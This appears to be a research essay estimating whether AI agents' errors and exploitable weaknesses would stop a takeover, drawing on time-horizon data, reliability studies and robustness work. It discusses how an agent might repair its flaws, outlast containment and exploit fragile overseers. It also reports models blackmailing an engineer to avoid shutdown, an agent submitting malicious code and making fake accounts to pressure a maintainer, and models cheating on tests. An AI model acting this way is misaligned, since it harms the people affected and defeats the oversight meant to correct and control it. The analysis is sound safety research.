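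This prediction applies to only part of a takeover. Most of the steps might resemble ordinary work, such as writing software, persuading people or moving money, and HOT gives little reason to expect severe failures in those. It gives more reason to expect failures in steps with no ordinary counterpart, such as running a power plant whose staff have realized that a takeover is under way. Even there, an unfamiliar situation won't necessarily expose a weakness. Most of the positions in KataGo's Go games are new to it, and it plays nearly all of them superbly.

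A simpler argument doesn't depend on unfamiliarity at all. A takeover would be long, and a long task offers many chances to fail.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a takeover takes 500 steps, every step has to succeed, and the agent has a 99 percent chance of success at each one, independently of the others. The chance that it completes all of them is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent. An agent this reliable would be very good at most jobs, yet it would almost certainly fail at this one.

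The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If its error rate is e and it notices and repairs a share c of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

If the agent repairs 95 percent of its errors, it makes one fatal error every 2,000 steps on average, and its chance of success rises to 78 percent. The chance is only 8 percent if it repairs half of its errors, and 95 percent if it repairs 99 percent of them. Nobody knows how many steps a takeover would need or how reliable an agent would be at each, so these figures only show how strongly the chance of success depends on repairing errors.

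This argument also differs from HOT in predicting that accumulating errors will spoil any long task, including familiar ones, and will do less harm as agents improve. Agents' measured performance on ordinary long tasks is therefore direct evidence for or against it.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent works. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. For every minute of human work in a task, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error, however much of the task it has already done. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life. If T is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of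 completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

An agent that completes 24-hour tasks half the time would complete 48-hour tasks a quarter of the time. It would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less, roughly 1/69 of 24 hours.

The model fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had estimated 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would allow. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent.

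Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a model in which the hazard can change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. A falling hazard means that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their k was no lower. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the constant-hazard model was probably wrong and put the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

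The table shows how much the choice matters for an agent, or a person, with a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours.

| Hazard | Longest task with 99% success | Success on a 240-hour task | Success on a 1,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 21 minutes | 0.1% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Falling, typical agent (k = 0.6) | 75 seconds | 6% | 0.15% |
| Falling, people (k = 0.37) | 1 second | 20% | 6% |

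A falling hazard rate makes success much more likely on very long tasks, such as a takeover. It also shortens the 99 percent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. But the formula is hard to believe for such short tasks, since it implies that skilled people fail more than 1 percent of tasks that take longer than a second. METR's curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99 percent horizon around 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

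The cause of a falling hazard is also uncertain. Agents might recover better as they go, or they might fail early on the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones still running. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant. A takeover is a single task, so if mixing is the explanation, an agent halfway through would be no safer from error than when it started.

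### What newer measurements add

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours, the 99 percent horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard and about two minutes under k = 0.6.

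Nobody has checked either figure directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI systems. A rule that predicts errors from task length therefore works worst on short tasks, and the 99 percent horizon is probably short.

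ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the pace continues and k stays the same, accumulated error would be only a temporary protection. Tasks of the length that agents now complete half the time would be completed 99 percent of the time after about six doublings, or 22 months, under a constant hazard, and after about ten doublings, or three years, with k at 0.6.

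METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how cheating was scored. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A takeover has no rule against cheating, so the lower figure may understate what such an agent could do. But a shortcut that fools an automatic grader may achieve nothing in the real world. The higher figure is also well outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

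### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Time horizons combine skill and steadiness in one number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the two separately. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

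Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0 if it solves it half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. They measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy. To alter the conditions, they made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded the instructions.

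Accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The robustness results give much less support to the fragility claim. Most models did nearly as well when tools failed or data formats changed as they did normally. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, though the newest models coped modestly better. An agent following its own plan might not depend on anyone's wording, but it would certainly encounter broken tools and unexpected formats. The tested changes were mild compared with anything a takeover would involve, but the results still count against the idea that agents fail as soon as something unexpected happens.

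Low consistency is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because consistency can be well below accuracy only while agents still fail a substantial share of their tasks. An agent that succeeds at least 99 percent of the time on every task has a consistency score of at least 0.96.

Recognizing its own failures is a more serious problem for an agent, because it can't repair an error it hasn't noticed. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were. Recent models' average confidence matched their accuracy better than earlier models' did. But on the general tasks, recent models were no better at telling which of their attempts had failed, and some of the newest were worse. This is a reason to doubt that agents already repair 95 percent of their errors, although judging a finished task is different from catching a mistake midway.

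### Whether errors become less coherent

An agent could also fail because its errors stop adding up to anything. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents might be more of a "hot mess", meaning that they pursue no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

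Bias is the part of the error that repeats, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next, as when the scale gives a different weight each time. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that was random. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may have been slightly less coherent. The researchers conclude that failures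 of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics attacked both the measure and the conclusion. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by the forum writer RobertM, objects that error-incoherence, the random share of a model's error, doesn't measure how much error there is. Suppose a new model cuts the total error from 0.10 to 0.01 and the random part from 0.04 to 0.008. Its error-incoherence doubles, from 40 to 80 percent, though it has much less error of both kinds and would be better at a takeover. RobertM also notes that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or rose with model size. A reply from the paper's side conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially for superintelligence, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion.

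*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of how the questions work, even if length had no effect on the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that it groups together failures with different causes and fixes.

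The experiments therefore show that long attempts and inconsistent errors go together in models from 2025, but not that a more capable agent would be too incoherent to carry out a plan. They may even be evidence against this, because random errors are the easiest kind to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, where an agent usually can't go back and try again.

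### How an agent could succeed despite its errors

Many agents could try in parallel. If each attempt has a 0.7 percent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 48 percent. But the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure would warn people and copies of a model share its weaknesses. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of GPT-5 would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

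Agents could use their numbers to check each other. If three agents vote on every step and their 1 percent errors are independent, the group gets a step wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and its chance of completing 500 steps is 86 percent. The forum post *On economics of ASI agents* points out that dividing the work among agents may instead make failure more likely. If the hazard falls as an agent works, each new agent starts again at the high early rate. With k at 0.6, if one agent completes a task half the time, splitting it among ten fresh agents would cut the chance of success to about 18 percent. The reply that agents can benefit from their numbers still has some evidence behind it, from the averaging experiment and from the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents shared what they learned and achieved their goal.

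The people an agent is trying to displace might also not notice its errors, or the errors might not harm its plan. In 500 steps at 99 percent reliability, an agent makes five errors on average. If only one error in ten alerts anyone or blocks the plan, the agent has a 61 percent chance of success even if it repairs none of them. Errors in real systems can stay harmless for months, as a flaw in CrowdStrike's software did before an update exposed it. But nobody has measured how often a failed step in a takeover would reveal the agent, and a single error might be enough to do so.

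The evidence on whether skills transfer to new settings is mixed. Agents coped well with broken tools, and those that attacked Hugging Face improvised in an unplanned situation. They do much worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

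This is the best current evidence that an agent would do worse in a takeover than its test scores suggest. A takeover would require many decisions that no automatic grader can score, such as whom to trust and when to act. But performing worse than a good employee is much less severe than the sudden collapse that HOT predicts, and it may only reflect skills that developers have yet to train.

An agent could also wait. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If that reflects a tenfold drop in the error rate, the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7 to 61 percent. The evidence for the trend is strong on METR's tasks, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations predicted. Waiting also doesn't improve a particular model, so the agent would have to depend on later models that shared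 its aims, and time-horizon data are no reason to expect that they would.

Finally, a takeover might happen through many ordinary tasks that training already covers. The shop manager in the earlier example gets the lease, the bank accounts and the keys by doing the job well. Agents could come to run companies, write the software that others depend on and advise officials, without attempting anything that looked like a takeover. Errors would not accumulate in the same way, because failing at one task need not spoil the others. METR likewise counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. People would also fix many of the errors, since they would want the work done.

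Nobody has observed a takeover of this kind, so the evidence for it is indirect. Agents already do much of this work, and they are most reliable on tasks like those in their training. If they can gain control by doing such tasks, the weaknesses HOT predicts would offer little protection, because HOT also predicts that agents are strong in common conditions. Agents would face unfamiliar conditions only when people tried to take control back, and by then an agent might be able to fail badly and still keep control.

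## Whether a weakness could be used in time, and when it makes matters worse

People can't count on accidents to stop a takeover attempt, so they might have to exploit one of the agent's weaknesses deliberately. They would need to find the weakness and use it before the agent repaired it. The same weakness could also make an attempt more likely, or help one succeed.

### A flaw that a very capable agent might keep

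Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw that makes it choose badly in certain situations. (AGI and ASI stand for artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence.) Such a flaw is an Achilles heel if it has four properties:

1. Implantability: design or training can introduce it.
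2. Stability: it stays in the system over time.
3. Impairment: it causes failures in unusual situations.
4. Subtlety: it does little or no harm in ordinary situations.

The Achilles Heel hypothesis is that an agent can be very good at achieving its goals and still have flaws of this kind. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) predicts similar weaknesses, but we can't infer from it whether a very capable agent would keep them.

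One of Casper's examples is a game with two boxes. A predictor has a copy of the agent's program, which reveals which box the agent will pick. The predictor puts a bill for $1 in that box and $3 in the other. The agent knows all this and may refuse to play. It follows causal decision theory, which tells it to choose the act with the best effects. Its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it treats the contents as fixed. If it thinks there is a chance q that the predictor expected it to pick Box A, it values the boxes, in dollars, at

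Box A: 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q

Box B: 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1.

These values add up to 2 whatever q is, so at least one box always seems to be worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays, picks that box and loses $1. After 100 rounds it has lost $100, although it expected a gain every time. It loses because it ignores the best evidence about the contents, which is the choice it is about to make. An agent could use causal decision theory for a long time without trouble, because in most situations the theory leads to the same choices as its rivals.

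It would be hard to stop a takeover with such a game. The game works only if the agent follows the rules, and Casper points out that nobody can expect this of an arbitrarily powerful agent, which might steal the money instead. People could also get much the same behavior from an agent without the flaw by paying it to do what they want.

The flaw may not last, either. An agent that understands decision theory might correct its own reasoning, and Casper notes that reading the paper could help it do so. An agent that expected such a game could also rewrite itself beforehand. If it built a successor, it might not repeat the training that implanted the flaw. Most Achilles heels are therefore unstable by default in a system that builds other systems.

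Casper argues from theory and reports no experiments. Casper makes a good case that a very capable agent can have a severe flaw, but not that ordinary training produces such flaws. The Go programs are the closest experimental evidence, since their weakness to ring attacks survived several attempts to fix it. But KataGo couldn't read about its weakness or retrain itself, and nobody has shown that a severe flaw survives in an agent that can do both.

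### Three futures for robustness

Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, estimated when researchers would fix the exploitable weaknesses in AI systems. They gave a 20 percent chance that this would happen before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy and society. They gave a 45 percent chance that it would happen afterward and a 35 percent chance that it would never happen.

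The problem counts as solved if attackers can't, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this standard even if attackers could trick it into giving up 10 percent more in every trade. It could also meet the standard if attackers could divert most of its resources for a while, as long as they did no permanent harm and eventually ran out of tricks. But a temporary diversion might be enough for people to stop a takeover, so a system that meets the standard could still have a useful weakness.

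These odds imply an 80 percent chance that the first transformative systems would still be exploitable. That supports the first of the four conditions, that a severe weakness exists, but it is only a personal judgment made in 2023. It is weaker evidence that the weakness would last, because once much of the world's income depended on AI, companies and governments would have a strong reason to pay for robustness, and AI systems could do some of the research. Gleave and McLean compare this to cryptography, where codebreakers had the advantage for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when they wrote.

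If robustness follows the same course, a weakness will help people only if the agent acts before anyone finds a solution, and a patient agent could wait. If nobody ever finds one, the weakness will last, but so will the weaknesses of every AI system that people rely on. Gleave and McLean think it's plausible that nobody will, because progress in AI tends to improve attacks as well as defenses. Intelligent people can still be manipulated too, as cults show.

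A commenter on the post argued that people could use these weaknesses to protect themselves. For example, an agent that had secretly broken into a server might have trouble hiding the break-in from people who kept testing it with jailbreaks. The commenter suggested that developers might ideally make agents robust to most attacks but leave a few secret weaknesses. But people would need those weaknesses most once agents could retrain themselves without permission, and the commenter guessed that, overall, solving robustness would do more good than harm.

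Someone replying on the post's side agreed that such weaknesses could be useful, but predicted that transformative AI systems would eventually make themselves robust if a practical solution existed. There might be only a short period when an agent was dangerous and deceptive but couldn't yet repair itself, though a weakness could still give an early warning during that time.

A weakness could more realistically be used to detect a takeover attempt early than to stop one already under way. Before an attempt, testers can choose when to question an agent and can run it as often as they like, and a single revealing answer may be enough to warn them. They lose most of these advantages once the attempt begins.

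### What people would need

People would first need a model to practice their attacks on. The attackers that beat KataGo trained against frozen copies of it, and attacks developed on vulnerable language models carry over poorly to robust ones. A developer would normally still have a copy of an agent that had escaped, but other companies and governments probably wouldn't unless the model's weights were public. Even the developer's copy would become less useful if the escaped agent kept learning or retrained itself.

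They would also need time. Suppose, to take invented figures, that finding a flaw takes 30 days on average, that the chance of finding it is the same each day, and that people have only a week. Their chance of success is 1 − e^(−7/30), or about 21 percent. If the agent is looking for the flaw too, people must find it first. Let a be the rate at which people find the flaw, b the rate at which the agent finds and repairs it, and w the time available. The chance that people find it first, and in time, is

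a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)w)).

If the agent works three times as fast as people, their chance falls to 15 percent. Even with unlimited time, their chance would be only 25 percent.

People have an important advantage because they need only one flaw, while the agent has to repair all of them. If there were five flaws and people could search for each at the same rate, their chance of finding at least one in time would rise from 15 percent for one flaw to 56 percent. This assumes the flaws are independent. If they have a common cause, the agent might remove all five with one repair.

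People can also look for weaknesses long before any takeover attempt, but then they have to keep what they find secret. Developers normally repair the flaws they discover because criminals might exploit them, so someone would have to leave a flaw in place deliberately and hope that neither the agent nor an outsider found it. Agents learn from published text and can search the web, so a published description might reach them. They may also learn a good deal from their surroundings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported in April 2026 that it had placed an open-source agent in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline.

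Using a flaw reveals it too. If the agent survived the first attack, people might not get a second chance.

An attack also has to reach the agent. KataGo must respond to every move, but an agent attempting a takeover can ignore a message or have a less important system read it first. Ignoring more information makes it safer from attack, but it can't ignore everything because it needs to know what its opponents are doing. Even the threat of an attack might therefore slow it down.

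Finally, the agent might be running as many identical copies. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim contrasts software with ecosystems, where several species can often do the same job, so losing one need not be a disaster. Extra copies of a program add little protection of this kind because they share its bugs. One attack might therefore disable every copy of an agent, whereas some of Australia's rabbits resisted the myxoma virus.

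But the copies can share a repair as easily as a flaw. If an attack disabled 990 of 1,000 copies, the remaining ten could work out what had happened, repair themselves and restart the others. Manheim notes that having to patch software in many places slows recovery, which would give people some extra time. People would still have to disable nearly every copy at once, or use the interruption to shut down the computers the copies ran on.

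### How quickly an agent could repair itself

Developers already automate much of the search for flaws, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. An agent with access to its own weights and enough computing power could search itself for flaws in a similar way. But an automated search mostly finds failures that its scoring method can detect, and it is hard to score an agent's response to a situation that has never occurred.

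AI systems are also starting to design repairs. Anthropic had AI agents try to correct ten alignment failures, cases where a model doesn't reliably behave as its developer intends. Anthropic calls the results early positive signs that automating this kind of training could soon become practical. However, its tests only approximate real misbehavior, and it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. Similarly, if an agent repaired itself, the repair might work in the agent's own tests but fail during a takeover.

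Ordinary software allows a stronger kind of repair, because programmers can sometimes prove that a program lacks certain flaws. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took experts about 20 person-years. Manheim cites the view that progress in such proof methods could reduce security flaws. An agent that could write the proofs itself might secure its own software much faster than people could.

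These proofs protect code but not a model's weights, because nobody can yet define precisely what it means for an agent never to misjudge a situation. By contrast, a programmer can specify exactly what it means for a program never to read the wrong part of memory, and a computer can then check a proof that covers every input up to a given size.

Researchers can prove some narrower facts about trained networks, such as that no change to an image smaller than a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. Gleave and McLean report that one of the best methods of the time could certify correct answers for 77.8 percent of images in a standard collection, but only for extremely small changes. The share fell to 54.6 percent for changes up to three times as large, which were still invisible to people. By comparison, the best ordinary classifier was right 91 percent of the time. Even a perfect certificate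 of this kind would cover only small changes to images, not the many other ways someone might mislead an agent.

Proofs about code would help both sides in a struggle for control. An agent could use them to make the computers it ran on harder for people to break into. People could use them to secure power grids, banks and the computers that hold AI models, making it harder for an agent to attack these systems or escape. If defenders of important systems acted first, the proofs would probably reduce takeover risk, even though they would remove some weaknesses that people might have exploited.

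### How fragility could help a takeover

Outsiders can exploit a fragile agent too. Attackers can already use prompt injection to make agents work against their users, and a more capable agent would be a more valuable target. Gleave and McLean expect governments to be among the attackers, perhaps with AI systems of their own. If a person used a hijacked agent to seize power, that would be a coup rather than an AI takeover, unless the person then lost control of the agent. But a rogue AI system could also hijack other agents, and their weaknesses would add to its power.

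Gleave and McLean worry most about fragile AI overseers, the systems that help people train and check other AI systems. If training rewards an agent for scoring well with an overseer, it will reinforce any behavior that earns a high score, including behavior that exploits the overseer's mistakes. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They rate the risk of exploitation as high when the overseer supplies the reward, but low to medium when the agent learns by imitating examples or the overseer is mainly an auditing tool.

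This gives the agent an advantage over the people trying to contain it. They might get only a few attempts to exploit its weaknesses, while training may have given the agent constant practice at exploiting its overseer's.

A commenter on the post objected that if people correct an overseer often enough, it only has to judge the agent's current behavior reasonably well, not be robust against every possible input. Larger models also seem to need fewer corrections. The reply was that people could still have to make an enormous number of corrections if nearly every exploit required its own. Rewarding bad behavior even briefly might also create a tendency that survives later training because the agent learns to hide it.

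The disagreement is largely about how much correcting one exploit protects against related ones. The developer of KataGo, a Go program, corrected one ring attack after another, but this didn't stop new variants. Language models generalize better than KataGo, though, so their overseers may need to make fewer corrections.

Developers can also limit the damage. After correcting an overseer, they can retrain the agent from an earlier version so that it doesn't keep what it learned from the overseer's mistake. They can use several different overseers, in the hope that at least one will notice a problem. But different systems can share a flaw. Manheim gives the example of Spectre, a group of related security flaws that affected many kinds of processors because they all used the same general technique to save time.

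Society itself is also fragile. Manheim suggests that as technology develops, the systems people depend on become so complex and interconnected that a large enough shock could cause a general collapse. If a system needs all N of its parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

1 − Π(1 − Fᵢ).

If a system has 50 parts and each independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 39 percent. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, so it has many more ways to fail than a farm that needed only a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals.

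The dependence is often hidden. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Going back to an older technology may be impossible because companies have scrapped the machines and the people who knew how to use them have left. An agent that studied these connections could find weak points their owners had overlooked.

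Manheim discusses collapse in general, not attacks by AI, and doesn't claim that the risk is critical yet. An agent that causes damage also doesn't necessarily gain control. It needs electricity and computer chips, so a general collapse might defeat it too, and it might gain more by threatening one. Past outages mostly ended within hours or days because crews could still make repairs. An agent that prevented repairs could do much more lasting harm. People might then stop the agent and still be unable to restore what they had lost, which is a reason to keep the fourth condition's probability well below one.

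### When restraint is the fragile part

A weakness in an agent's restraint is more dangerous than one in its skill. An agent has reason to fix mistakes that hinder its goal, but repairing whatever used to stop it from doing harm wouldn't help it reach that goal. Developers would have to make that repair themselves, before a situation arises that exposes the flaw.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt. The researchers tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. The researchers concluded that the models often misbehaved when they could act for themselves because this training hadn't covered such situations.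 HOT would predict this, since the training had concentrated on the most familiar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced its misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more such examples lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases so close to the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. They warn that such a repair can make misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

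A different kind of training used examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. It produced the same improvement on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

In experiments on models with about 4 billion parameters, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a behavior carried over better when training included the reason for it. A model's restraint therefore need not be fragile, and can carry over to unfamiliar situations if the model learns why it should behave well.

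In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*). In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

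Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a false belief about its surroundings can't fully explain the attacks. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to complete a task.

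These results also count against one of Casper's suggestions for containing an agent. An agent that believed it was in a simulation might behave well, for fear that the people running the simulation would shut it down. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway.

None of this was a takeover attempt, and nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often a released model would do such things. But the model could still plan an elaborate deception after its restraint had failed. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers. AISI also reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

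More capable models don't seem to be consistently better or worse at restraint. In a separate analysis of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute thinks the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. Developers may therefore be able to make restraint more robust, but they can't assume it will improve as models become more capable.

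### A worked estimate

The earlier formula reduces takeover risk by p₁p₂p₃p₄, the chance that a weakness stops an attempt. It leaves out the possibility that fragility makes attempts more likely. If fragile restraint and fragile overseers raise the number of attempts by a share a, and the added attempts are as likely to succeed as the others, the corrected risk is approximately

R × (1 + a) × (1 − p₁p₂p₃p₄),

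where R is the risk before accounting for the agent's fragility. Society's own weaknesses belong in R, because they help an agent whether or not it is fragile.

The table compares two sets of invented inputs. In the pessimistic case, the agent probably has a severe weakness, but people have little chance to practice, the agent repairs most of its flaws, and people often stop it too late. In the optimistic case, people have prepared for years, the agent repairs itself slowly, and people usually remain in control after it fails.

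| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| A severe weakness exists (p₁) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Something triggers it during the attempt (p₂) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The agent hasn't repaired it (p₃) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The failure leaves people in control (p₄) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance that the weakness stops an attempt | 3% | 37% |
| Change in risk if attempts are no more likely | 3% lower | 37% lower |
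| Change in risk if attempts are 10% more likely | 7% higher | 31% lower |
| What a 10% risk becomes with more attempts | 10.7% | 6.9% |

The two cases assign similar probabilities to a severe weakness existing. In the pessimistic case, raising p₁ from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the chance of stopping an attempt only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent, while raising p₃ from 0.30 to 0.70 increases that chance to 6.7 percent. More evidence that agents have flaws would therefore change the estimate much less than evidence about how quickly agents can repair them.

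Fragility raises the overall risk if a is greater than P/(1 − P), where P is the chance that a weakness stops an attempt. To do so, it must make attempts more than about 3 percent likelier in the pessimistic case and about 59 percent likelier in the optimistic case. P and a also tend to rise together, because training that leaves severe weaknesses in an agent's skill probably leaves some in its restraint. Someone who assumes that p₁ is high should therefore hesitate to assume that a is zero.
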